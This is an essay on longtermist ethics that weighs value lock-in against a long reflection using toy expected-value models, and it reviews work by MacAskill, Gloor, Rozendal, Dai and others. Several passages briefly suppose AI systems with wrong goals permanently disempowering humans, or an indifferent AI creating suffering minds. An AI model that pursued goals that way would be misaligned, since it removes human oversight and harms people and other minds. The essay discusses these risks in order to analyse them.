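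They defend the conclusion by arguing that most plausible moral theories are demanding. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a mostly great future has to use most of the reachable universe in close to the best way. Other theories cap the value of good things but add up bad things separately, so in a huge civilization even a tiny proportion of suffering could outweigh much of the good. A theory can avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap, but this has an implausible consequence. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy star system could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

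The value of a future may be more like the product of several factors than their sum, so that a low score on one factor greatly reduces the total. In one toy model, each factor is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

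The worked example changes a lot if value behaves like this. Suppose civilization has to answer five independent questions like the choice between A and B, and each wrong answer removes four fifths of the remaining value.

| Accuracy on each question | Expected worth with one question | Expected worth with five questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 64 | 10.7 |
| 0.60 (today's best guess) | 68 | 14.5 |
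| 0.65 | 72 | 19.3 |
| 0.80 | 84 | 41.8 |

Raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about a quarter to the expected worth with one question and nearly triples it with five. Waiting would remain the better choice up to a risk of catastrophe of about 19 percent with one question and 65 percent with five. Fragile value therefore makes the future look worse but makes better judgement more valuable. It also makes a small decline in judgement more damaging. With five questions, a fall in accuracy from 0.6 to 0.55 loses about a quarter of the expected worth.

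### Whether people would converge on the right view

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether future people would aim at the good and find it, which they call "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence, or WAM-convergence. Convergence is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if they correctly understand what makes a future good, and motivational if that understanding gives them a significant motive to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume reasonably good conditions, in which a mostly great future has not already been ruled out, for example by an early lock-in.

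WAM-convergence also requires people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and who would therefore switch causes on learning that another mattered more. Someone who fights poverty out of concern for the poor might not switch. If such convergence were likely, even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was good and bringing it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

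MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that further reflection will bring people's moral views together. They accept that people agree about a lot today, but much of this agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. It may break down once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could increase disagreement, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions get further apart the longer they walk.

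Superintelligent advisers would not necessarily help either. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, and people may use AI in the same way. They may also ignore what their wiser selves would say. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that years of ethical thought would lead them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that great wealth will make people more generous as they run out of things to want for themselves. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, while their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return.

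The main argument against WAM-convergence applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, people are more likely to agree about them, but the facts may be so strange that few would want to act on them. If moral beliefs always motivate, people might avoid finding out what is right. If they don't, people might find out and do nothing. If there are no moral facts, what people ought to do is closer to what they already want, but there is nothing to make them all reach the same conclusion. To converge, even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

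MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with AI systems or aliens. Shared human preferences seem to them too vague to determine one very specific future. They think it more likely either that almost nobody would converge or that something about the world would lead many kinds of beings to the same answer.

These are good reasons to doubt that later people will reach near-perfect agreement, but weaker reasons to doubt that they will judge better than people today, which is all the option-value argument needs. A later generation could fall far short of the 50 percent mark and still do much better than a settlement fixed now. When he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it might be. His estimate is now between 5 and 10 percent.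 That figure averages over every way things might go, including early lock-ins, so it doesn't measure how well people would do after a long and open debate.

### Whether trade could replace agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining. Even if only a minority find the right moral view and act on it, perhaps as few as one person in a million, weighted by power, they could still get much of what they want by trading with people who care less about those things. A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. Similarly, people with ordinary tastes might build their utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted.

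In the worked example, a compromise between the supporters of A and B might be worth 90 whichever side was right. That is more than the 84 expected from a later decision-maker who picks one side with an accuracy of 0.8, and it requires no moral learning. But if people could strike the same bargain today, they would not need to wait, so trade favors waiting only if later people would be better at it. They might be, since superintelligent systems could search for good bargains and enforce contracts that nobody can break.

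Trade works badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same resources for different uses. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, so either would find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who want as much as possible as among people in general. If altruism is rare, altruists would still be a small minority of that group.

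Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out just a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked deeply into this problem, despite its importance.

### When reflection goes wrong

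All this assumes that people who reflect will at least not become worse judges. Wei Dai (2026) questions this in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, objecting that the phrase "long reflection" suggests humanity's main problem is a lack of time to think. In Dai's view, people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they don't realize how bad. Flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding philosophies such as Objectivism easily mislead them, and they tend to treat morality as a contest for status. More time wouldn't cure these faults by itself, and it would give manipulators more opportunities.

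A commenter on Dai's post adds that people's moral intuitions come from familiar situations and may fail in strange ones. A high-school student who feels certain that she wants to be a doctor may train for ten years and discover in her first month at work that she hates it, but she can still resign. But if a civilization turned everyone into matter that feels only bliss, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. The commenter also points out that what people learn first affects how they understand everything they learn later, so two equally sincere attempts at reflection could reach different conclusions.

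Dai still wants to keep the question open, because humans have somehow made progress on these faults over a very long time and might continue if nobody gets the power to derail the process. In a reply to the post, Ord agreed with much of this and said that the long reflection would have to include fixing such faults. He is more optimistic because people made progress over the last three thousand years even though very few were free to think about these matters. He believes humanity should succeed if it removes the traps and takes long enough, and he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. But people might not notice a slow change that also made them more confident in their judgement, and Dai considers overconfidence one of humanity's main faults.

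Some people might never improve, however long they reflected. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as the sources. Malevolent people don't share our aim, so they are a problem of value overlap. Fanatics are harder to classify, since they may sincerely want to do what is right but be so certain of their answer that no evidence can change it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that fanatics divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them" and are willing to use any means. It identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800.

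Althaus suggests that some fanatics with access to superhuman AI would not learn that they were wrong, because they would see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil and would use AI to make the world fit those beliefs instead. He also warns that fanatical disagreements about basic values may leave no room for trade or compromise, so bargaining might not prevent a bad outcome either.

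In the worked example, a fanatic who is certain of the wrong settlement does as much harm as a decision-maker with different aims, so waiting stops being worthwhile at the same point, a 25 percent chance of getting a fanatic. If the fanatic would create something worth minus 100, the limit falls to about 9 percent. These figures show why, as Althaus says, the problem matters much more to people who are mainly worried about s-risks than to those who mainly hope for a wonderful future.

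### Whether AI advisers narrow opinion

People correct one another best when they make different mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly between A and B, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all repeat what one adviser told them, the vote is only as accurate as the adviser. A society in which everyone consults the same few AI systems might therefore lose some of the benefit of having many people judge a question.

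*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. Chatbots learn from what people write and influence what people believe, and developers train the next versions on what people then write. In the paper's mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gets fresh evidence of their own and also hears the AI's opinion, which they treat as independent evidence even though the AI formed it partly by listening to them. People therefore count their own beliefs twice and become overconfident, and the AI learns this overconfidence from them and passes it on.

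The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, they always settle on a false answer with growing confidence, however much evidence they collect. With 100 people and one AI, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against convergence on a false answer.

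They also ran a simulation in which copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. On each of four topics, the simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarized their own beliefs. In all eight runs, opinions bunched near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people received no new evidence that might have corrected them, and a small language model may be much easier to sway than a person.

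The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. To check that this didn't just reflect different people joining, they looked at the most active 1 percent of users. All six analyses pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, since something else may have changed at the same times.

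The WildChat results also concern the topics people typed about, and people can raise fewer topics without changing their opinions. Less variety doesn't always mean less accuracy. In the mathematical model, people also come to agree when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, but they agree on the truth. The study therefore clearly explains how AI advice could make a whole society less accurate, but offers weak evidence that this has started to happen.

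### Whether anyone can know

Some sceptics think such forecasts are hopeless. They see no good reason to believe that empowering our descendants is impartially better than doing the opposite, because either belief rests on a judgement call about an extremely complicated future. The objection arose in debates about extinction. *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* asks whether optimism about humanity's survival comes from a reliable source or from something like an evolutionary pressure to want children, which would favour optimism whether or not it was justified. The paper does not settle the question.

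The evolutionary explanation is a little too easy, because evolution might just as well have favored people who cared about their own families and ignored distant generations, or who never wasted effort on such questions. If it had strongly favored the belief that more people are better, it would also be odd that so many people feel no moral reason to create happy people. These replies remove one reason to distrust the optimists' judgement, but they don't show that it is reliable.

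Scepticism affects the lock-in argument differently, because that argument compares two groups of fallible people. Someone who has no idea whether later people will judge better or worse might treat them as being as accurate as people today. In that case nothing is gained by waiting to learn more, and in the worked example even a 5 percent risk of catastrophe makes it better to fix A now. A stricter sceptic would refuse to assign any figure, but would then have no basis for trusting today's 60 percent either.

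The best reply is that later people, if they keep the records, will have every argument available today as well as whatever anyone has discovered since, so they should do worse only if something corrupts their judgement. That could happen, for the reasons Dai and Althaus give. But some of the missing knowledge is fairly ordinary, such as which animals and machines can suffer, and it would improve decisions on many moral views. This supports waiting some decades to learn such facts more than it supports waiting ten thousand years for progress in philosophy.

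## Testing whether anyone in a bad future could use the option

Learning more by waiting helps only if someone is able and willing to act on it. The calculations so far have used one figure for how likely later decision-makers are to share our values and one for how accurately they judge, regardless of how bad the future is. But some futures need correcting far more than others, and the people in them may be the least able or willing to do it. A fire brigade that reaches half of all fires in time is much less useful if it reaches nearly every dustbin fire and hardly any house fires.

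### How the objection developed

Critics first raised this problem against the claim that humanity should survive so that it can choose later whether to continue. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, calls that claim the naive argument from option value. In his terms, a downside-focused view in practice recommends making bad things less likely, while an upside-focused view gives priority to creating very good futures. Some effective altruists thought that even a small credence in upside-focused views, perhaps between 1 and 20 percent, made preventing extinction a top priority. They reasoned that if downside-focused views turned out to be right, our descendants could always leave space unsettled or settle it with great care.

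Gloor replies that this plan follows downside-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". If thoughtful altruists control the future and change course when they hear a good argument, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. He worries more about futures that go wrong by accident and pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control. He also thinks people today may be better placed than later people to reduce the most pressing of these risks, partly because it may be too late by then.

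In the same year, Brauner and Grosse-Holz set out what later people would need in order to use the option. They consider only the option of deciding not to settle space. Later people would need good enough values and an understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on moral reasons despite strong economic incentives to expand, and stop every group that wanted to set out on its own. Falling short on any one of these could make the option worthless, for example if a civilization with good values and accurate forecasts couldn't stop a single company from launching.

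People who met all these conditions would probably settle space fairly well anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems with the wrong goals, who would make worse decisions than we would. The two writers illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose there is an even chance that our reflected preferences are disvalue-focused, meaning that they put preventing bad things far above creating good ones, and an even chance that indifferent agents end up in control. If our preferences are disvalue-focused, settlement is worth −100 under indifferent agents and −10 under good ones. Good agents would use the option to turn the −10 into 0, but the −100 would remain. The two cases where our preferences aren't disvalue-focused are worth −5 and 100, so the option raises the average across all four cases only from −3.75 to −1.25.

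They also built a fuller model, in which the option was worth 0.07 when the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9.

Rozendal's 2019 master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, gave the objection its clearest form. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* comes from this thesis. Rozendal breaks Bostrom's 2013 passage into premises and rejects the step from deep uncertainty about our aims to great option value, because it assumes that later people could change course and would want to. Rozendal therefore sorts possible futures by people's ability, including their ability to coordinate, and by their motivation.

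| | Would want to change course if the future looked bad | Would not want to |
|---|---|---|
| **Could change course** | The option is usable, but the future is probably good already | People have the power to correct the future and leave it as it is |
| **Could not change course** | People see the problem and can't fix it | Nobody can fix the problem or cares to |

The option has value only in the top left cell, while most of the futures people fear belong in the other three. Rozendal allows for a few exceptions, in which wise and powerful people find good reason to think extinction would be better. But these people would also have to be unable to improve the future significantly in any other way, which would be strange given how capable they are.

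In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023), Oswald-Drummond collected several of these arguments and summarized them by asking why a world would be a dystopia if its inhabitants were able and willing to reflect together and act on their conclusions. Oswald-Drummond advises putting some effort into preventing the worst outcomes in advance, because nobody can rely on later people to do it, but does not recommend making extinction more likely.

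Earlier critics had mostly argued that the option is worth little, but DiGiovanni's reply to MacAskill in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, also from 2023, works even if the option is worth a great deal. The future stops being guided by human values if humans die out, but also if AI systems permanently disempower humans or if settlers scatter across space before people have reflected together. S-risks also tend to arise in the latter two kinds of future. Someone who wants to preserve the chance to reflect therefore has a reason to prevent those futures too, and no special reason to concentrate on extinction.

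### What an average can hide

The option's value depends on whether bad futures can correct themselves as often as good ones can. Suppose one future in five is bad and worth −100, and that correcting it would bring it to zero. If half of the bad futures and half of the good ones can correct themselves, the option adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 in expected value.

Now suppose people can correct course in 60 percent of good futures but only 10 percent of bad ones. The overall rate is still 50 percent, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. But the option now adds only 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.

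| Good futures able to correct themselves | Bad futures able to correct themselves | Overall rate | What the option adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 100% | 50% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 60% | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| 62.5% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

So with an overall rate of one half, the option could be worth anything from nothing to 20. Showing that civilizations generally become wiser and better organized would do little to defend the option unless this were also true of civilizations that were going badly. In the third row, raising the rate among good futures from 60 to 100 percent would add nothing to the option's value, while raising it among bad futures from 10 to 20 percent would double that value. Preventing one bad future in ten from going wrong would gain about as much as the whole option, which supports Oswald-Drummond's advice.

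Nobody has measured whether worse futures are also harder for the people in them to correct, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The argument for this correlation is that the same things that make a future bad, such as cruel rulers or a loss of control, also prevent people from correcting it. This is convincing for a world run by a sadist or by a machine whose goal is unrelated to human values, but less so for a world whose people mean well and have made a mistake.

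### How much of this applies to lock-in

The reader who objected to the post's title suggested something like "The option value argument for preventing extinction doesn't work" instead. This was partly because if "the option value argument" came to mean the one about extinction, people would think of extinction first and find it harder to discuss other examples. The complaint is fair, because the post's objection to the argument is somewhat weaker when the option is to revise a civilization's values.

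The option of ending civilization is useful only in a future that is worse than nothing, but the option of revising values is useful in any future that could be better, including pleasant ones, where people are more likely to be able and willing to use it. Suppose that each good future in the example is worth 68 if it keeps today's best guess about values and 84 if its people revise it. If people use the option in 60 percent of good futures and 10 percent of bad ones, it adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 16 = 7.7 in the good futures and 2 in the bad ones, for a total of 9.7. If they used it in 50 percent of all futures, it would add 16.4. The correlation between how good a future is and how likely its people are to use the option therefore removes about two fifths of the option's value, compared with four fifths when the option was useful only in bad futures.

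But most of what remains comes from improving futures that were already good. People who mainly want to prevent terrible suffering would still count only the 2, so the correlation objection is nearly as strong for them as before.

The two arguments also recommend different actions. Opponents of lock-in are trying to keep people in charge who are able and willing to correct a bad future, which survival alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose that half of the bad futures are bad because a ruling group has fixed its values. None of these can correct itself, but one in five of the other bad futures can, so the average rate among bad futures is again 10 percent. If a campaign kept half of the locked-in futures open, and 60 percent of those then corrected themselves, it would add 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, raising the value of correcting bad futures from 2 to 5. For locked-in futures, the objection supports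 the case against lock-in, since opponents of lock-in want to avoid a terrible world that nobody can correct.

An early draft of the post covered "undesirable lock-ins" as well as extinction. Another reader commented that preventing extinction is bad if the future will be bad, but that preventing undesirable lock-ins seems good whatever one expects of the future. Oswald-Drummond agreed that the post was really about extinction and promised to edit it, but did not think preventing a bad lock-in is always good, because the lock-in might be preventing something even worse.

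Oswald-Drummond included lock-ins to answer a version of the option-value argument that isn't about extinction. On this version, if people now prevent the milder kinds of lock-in, later people can coordinate to prevent s-risks. Oswald-Drummond conceded that this might be a weird argument to make, but it is quite close to the case against value lock-in. The correlation objection applies to it because people can avoid every deliberate lock-in and still be too divided to prevent a catastrophe, or not care enough to try.

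Gloor describes futures that could go wrong in this way. In one, an AI system indifferent to suffering creates huge numbers of suffering minds because they are slightly useful to it, for example as workers or as parts of a simulation. In another, several AI systems compete until the economy no longer serves anyone's original goals. A law against permanent constitutions would not stop either process, and people who wanted to intervene might have lost the power to do so by the time they understood what was happening.

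The same problem affects the accuracy of later decision-makers, even if nobody takes power away from them. Suppose they are equally likely to face a minor question or a major one. The right answer is always worth 100, while a wrong answer is worth 90 on the minor question and −100 on the major one. If they answer each correctly 80% of the time, the expected value is 79. If they always get the minor question right but get the major one right only 60% of the time, their average accuracy is still 80%, but the expected value falls to 60.

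MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about beings who can't speak up for themselves gives some reason to expect this pattern. A good record on questions where the victims can vote or strike may be weak evidence about the questions that matter most.

### Where the option keeps its value

Gloor thinks people exaggerate option value, but he doesn't dismiss it. Even a civilization that had reflected for a long time would face some risk of causing great suffering, so downside-focused conclusions would be useful to it if it reached them. Its people would also know more about the world and might, for instance, come to think that failing to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe was a bigger danger than causing it. In that case, a surviving civilization could help relieve that suffering.

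His remaining reason is that a correlation can also favor the option. If many people eventually adopt an upside-focused view, the future will probably contain more of what that view values than now seems likely. Suppose that, by the standards of such a view, the future is worth 100 if most people come to accept it and 20 if they don't. With even chances, the average is 60. But someone who expects to be persuaded only if most other people are too should use 100, because that is what the future would be worth if they held the view.

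Gloor concludes that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but not enough to make it a top priority for someone with only a small credence in upside-focused views. He thinks it becomes highly relevant for someone with a reasonably large credence in them.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest looking at where a person's uncertainty comes from. Someone who trusts future people but doesn't know which moral view is right should see a lot of option value in leaving the decision to them, while someone who is unsure about the future because future people may not be altruistic should see none. This distinction helps in judging arguments about lock-in, which often mix the two concerns. For example, the fear that a tyrant will take power is a good reason to prevent that, but it doesn't give us a reason to trust whoever governs instead.

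The objection is weakest where a future is bad because decent and capable people don't know something. Rozendal's table leaves out knowledge, so these people would appear in the cell where the future is supposed to look bright. But in Gloor's example, they might build a definition of suffering into an AI system's goals before they had thought enough about it, and leave out minds they would later have come to care about, such as digital minds resembling insects. They would want to correct the mistake, and could do so unless they had made the definition permanent.

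Gloor therefore thinks it very important that early AI designs not try to specify human values in full. He favors systems that people can keep correcting, and suggests first building an AI system with limited effects to prevent arms races and give everyone more time to think. So although Gloor is one of the main critics of option value as a reason to prevent extinction, he recommends something very like avoiding value lock-in.

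He also sees a case, independent of option value, for a shared norm of valuing reflection. People who are truly uncertain about their values have no incentive to advance one view at the expense of the others, so they should find it easier to cooperate. The norm would work only if people understood what the rival views recommend and had a roughly accurate idea of where reflection was likely to lead.

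People today might also be able to make correction more likely in futures that are going badly. DiGiovanni points out that later generations will know more about approaching s-risks but will have less time to prepare. He suggests studying the risk factors in advance, writing detailed guides to them, and promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. Norms seem more promising than guides, because a ruler who doesn't care about suffering can ignore a guide. A population that already considers certain acts unthinkable might be harder to ignore, at least while the ruler needs its cooperation.

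### When an open option makes things worse

Magnus Vinding, who writes about suffering-focused ethics, commented under Oswald-Drummond's post that option value also brings "option disvalue". If the future is open, people may lose control of it and bring about the worst possible outcome. The planner in the land model can ignore an unattractive option, so having it does no harm, but in a civilization somebody may take an option that most people would refuse.

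Rozendal similarly argues that if humanity survives, a small group of ambitious people might still wipe it out later, even when the future looks overwhelmingly good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider negative option value very unlikely, but they discuss only the option to decide, for altruistic reasons, against settling space. They doubt that altruistic people would decide against it exactly when settlement would be good. Rozendal's small group need not be altruistic, so both claims can be true.

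Option disvalue can be large enough to make a mediocre lock-in the better choice. Suppose a dull and somewhat unjust world government would last forever, and its rule is worth 40. If people prevent it from taking power, there is an 80 percent chance that the choice passes to a decision-maker whose settlement is worth 84 on average, and a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster is worth −100, keeping the future open is worth 0.8 × 84 − 0.2 × 100 = 47.2, which is better than the lock-in. If the disaster is worth −200, it is worth only 27.2, which is worse. The two choices are equal when the disaster is worth −136.

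Two people could therefore agree about every probability and still disagree about whether to prevent the lock-in, because one of them gives more weight to extreme suffering. This is a serious problem for the claim that people with any moral view can support keeping values open. Accepting lock-in to avoid something worse also gives would-be rulers an excuse, since nearly all of them can describe a worse outcome that might happen without them. To justify a permanent government on these grounds, its supporters would have to show that the disaster is likely and terrible, that the government would prevent it, and that the government would not eventually become a disaster itself.

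## Counting what it costs to keep options open

The 5 percent risk in the worked example stands for everything that might go wrong while a civilization keeps its values open. A real wait would also use up resources, and somebody would have to stop impatient people from ending it early. In the calculations below, fixing settlement A now is still worth 68. We also assume that later decision-makers share our aim and have an accuracy of 0.8, so a perfectly safe wait is worth 84.

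### Resources lost to delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that very advanced computers could perform 10⁴² operations a second using the energy of one star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ a second. On these figures, about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if all the people were biological, with ten billion around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion a second.

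These numbers seem to call for the greatest possible haste, but Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny proportion of what they could provide, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (Many later writers use his phrase for something else. As the EA Forum Wiki's *Astronomical waste* notes, they usually mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly.)

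Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year, and argues that this proportion matters more than the number of galaxies. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Light leaving Earth today could eventually reach anything now within about 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year annually. The reachable volume therefore shrinks each year by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion.

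At Ord's rate, a 10,000-year wait would put one in every 500,000 reachable galaxies out of reach. That is about 40,000 of 20 billion, but it would lower the value of waiting in the example by less than 0.0002. An improvement in accuracy of about 0.0002 percentage points would make up for it. Bostrom's comparison implies a faster loss, of up to one part in a billion a year, but even that would add up to only one part in 100,000 over 10,000 years.

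This reasoning doesn't work for people who discount the future. At a rate of 0.1 percent a year, a benefit that arrives in 10,000 years is worth about 1/22,000 as much as the same benefit today. Longtermists reject such discounting, but some people who reject it still have reason to hurry. Bostrom discusses person-affecting views, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, and we have no duty to create additional happy people. He argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of people alive today living to enjoy the settlement of space below 1 percent. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that everyone now alive will die of old age before space is settled. A 10,000-year pause would be terrible for the people who began it if it also held back research on aging.

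### Catastrophe during the wait

Bostrom's comparison can also count against waiting. If one percentage point of risk is as bad as 10 million years of delay, and a 10,000-year wait adds a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, the added risk is about ten times as bad as the delay. For most longtermists, then, the main concern about a long wait is how much risk it would add.

In the worked example, waiting is better than fixing A as long as the total risk of losing everything is below about 19 percent. The time it takes to reach that level depends on the risk per century.

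| Risk of losing everything, per century | How long waiting stays better than fixing A |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | About 116 years |
| 6.8% | 300 years |
| 1% | About 2,100 years |
| 0.21% | 10,000 years |
| 0.002% | About a million years |

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes Ord's estimates of extinction risk as 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. A 10,000-year reflection would therefore need the risk per century to stay at about a fifth of the twentieth century's level throughout. If the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, as in Ord's example of existential security, the total risk would never reach 19 percent. Waiting would be worth at least 76 however long it lasted.

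Only the risk that waiting adds should count against it. An asteroid could hit a civilization that had fixed its values just as easily as one still debating them, so the risk of an asteroid strike is no reason to hurry. But a pause might well add risk if it kept everyone on one planet when they could have spread out. It might also reduce risk, for example by delaying a dangerous technology until people knew how to control it.

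### When to stop waiting

A wait that passes the 19 percent limit is worse than no wait at all. People should stop waiting before then, as soon as the loss from another year of risk exceeds the gain from another year of learning.

If the later decision-maker's accuracy is a, a choice made now is worth 20 + 80a. One more year of waiting is worthwhile only if

80 × (the year's gain in accuracy) > (the year's risk) × (20 + 80a).

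With a risk of 0.1 percent a year and an accuracy of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.001 × 84 = 0.084. Accuracy must therefore rise by at least 0.00105, or about 0.105 percentage points, that year. If the risk were 1 percent a century, accuracy would have to rise by only about one percentage point a century.

Learning can't offset a constant annual risk forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent while the cumulative risk keeps growing. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of losing everything reaches 16 percent after about 174 years. Waiting that long to make a perfectly accurate choice would be worth no more, on average, than choosing immediately with 80 percent accuracy.

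Learning would probably also slow down as people ran out of easy discoveries. Suppose accuracy starts at today's 0.6 and reflection halves the remaining chance of error every century, or every thousand years if people are slower. The best time to stop is then as follows.

| Time to halve the chance of error | Risk per century | Best time to stop | Accuracy by then | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
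| 100 years | 1 in 6 | 62 years | 0.74 | 70.7 |
| 100 years | 1% | 450 years | 0.98 | 94.2 |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 780 years | 0.998 | 99.1 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 6 | At once | 0.60 | 68 |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 1,340 years | 0.84 | 76.4 |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 4,490 years | 0.98 | 94.3 |

Slow learners should wait longer than fast ones if the world is fairly safe, but shouldn't wait at all if it is as dangerous as Ord thinks this century is. None of these cases supports a wait of 10,000 years. With errors halving every thousand years, a wait that long would be best only if the risk were about 0.002 percent a century.

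The learning rates are invented, and a civilization couldn't measure its own accuracy. It would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often new arguments still changed careful people's minds. That sign could mislead it, since people also stop changing their minds when they become dogmatic. Still, the rule suggests that a civilization shouldn't plan to wait for a fixed time, whether three centuries or a million years. It should decide whether to keep waiting based on how much it is still learning and how safe it is.

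### The power to enforce a pause

Any group able to settle the stars or fix everyone's values could end the long reflection for everybody else. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, called the proposal "spectacularly bad", largely because of what it would take to stop such groups. He thinks the global coordination needed to prevent practically irreversible change would deserve the name "world government". He also thinks people would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, perhaps forever.

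Stocker has a similar worry, asking why people would ever want to stop if they could really keep a collective philosophy project going for 10,000 years.

How bad a permanent pause would be depends on the moral view. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a civilization that never left Earth would lose nearly all potential value, so a permanent pause would be about as bad as extinction. With a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, waiting would then be better than fixing A only if the chance of a permanent pause were below about 15 percent. Someone content with a peaceful and comfortable Earth forever has much less to fear from a permanent pause.

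In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that MacAskill wants civilization to have enough central power to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. Hanson complains that MacAskill doesn't consider the risk that such a power might itself cause the lock-in he wants to prevent. Hanson guesses that values will converge a lot faster if central organizations or global mobs regulate competition than if they leave it alone. He also suspects that many people like the idea of such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose in open competition.

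The rules might be intrusive. To keep any one culture from dominating, MacAskill considers international laws that would stop any country from becoming too populous, and compares them to antitrust law. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, replies that antitrust law allows monopolies gained by fair means. A population cap might also require the United States to stop immigration immediately. People might rush to enter a country if they knew it was close to its cap. If the growth came from births, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the cap without atrocities.

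*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that no institution has ever had the uncontested dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes, and argues that elections, separated powers and individual rights stop any institution from gaining it. A world authority able to forbid settlement throughout the galaxy would come much closer to that dominance than any government has so far.

Such an authority could still be worth having. Suppose that without a world authority there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will lock in values worth 20 during the wait, and that an authority would cut this to 5 percent. The authority makes the wait safer only if its own chance of locking in values that bad is below about 16 percent, which is a demanding standard for an institution that might have to last for centuries.

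### Irreversible steps on the way to safety

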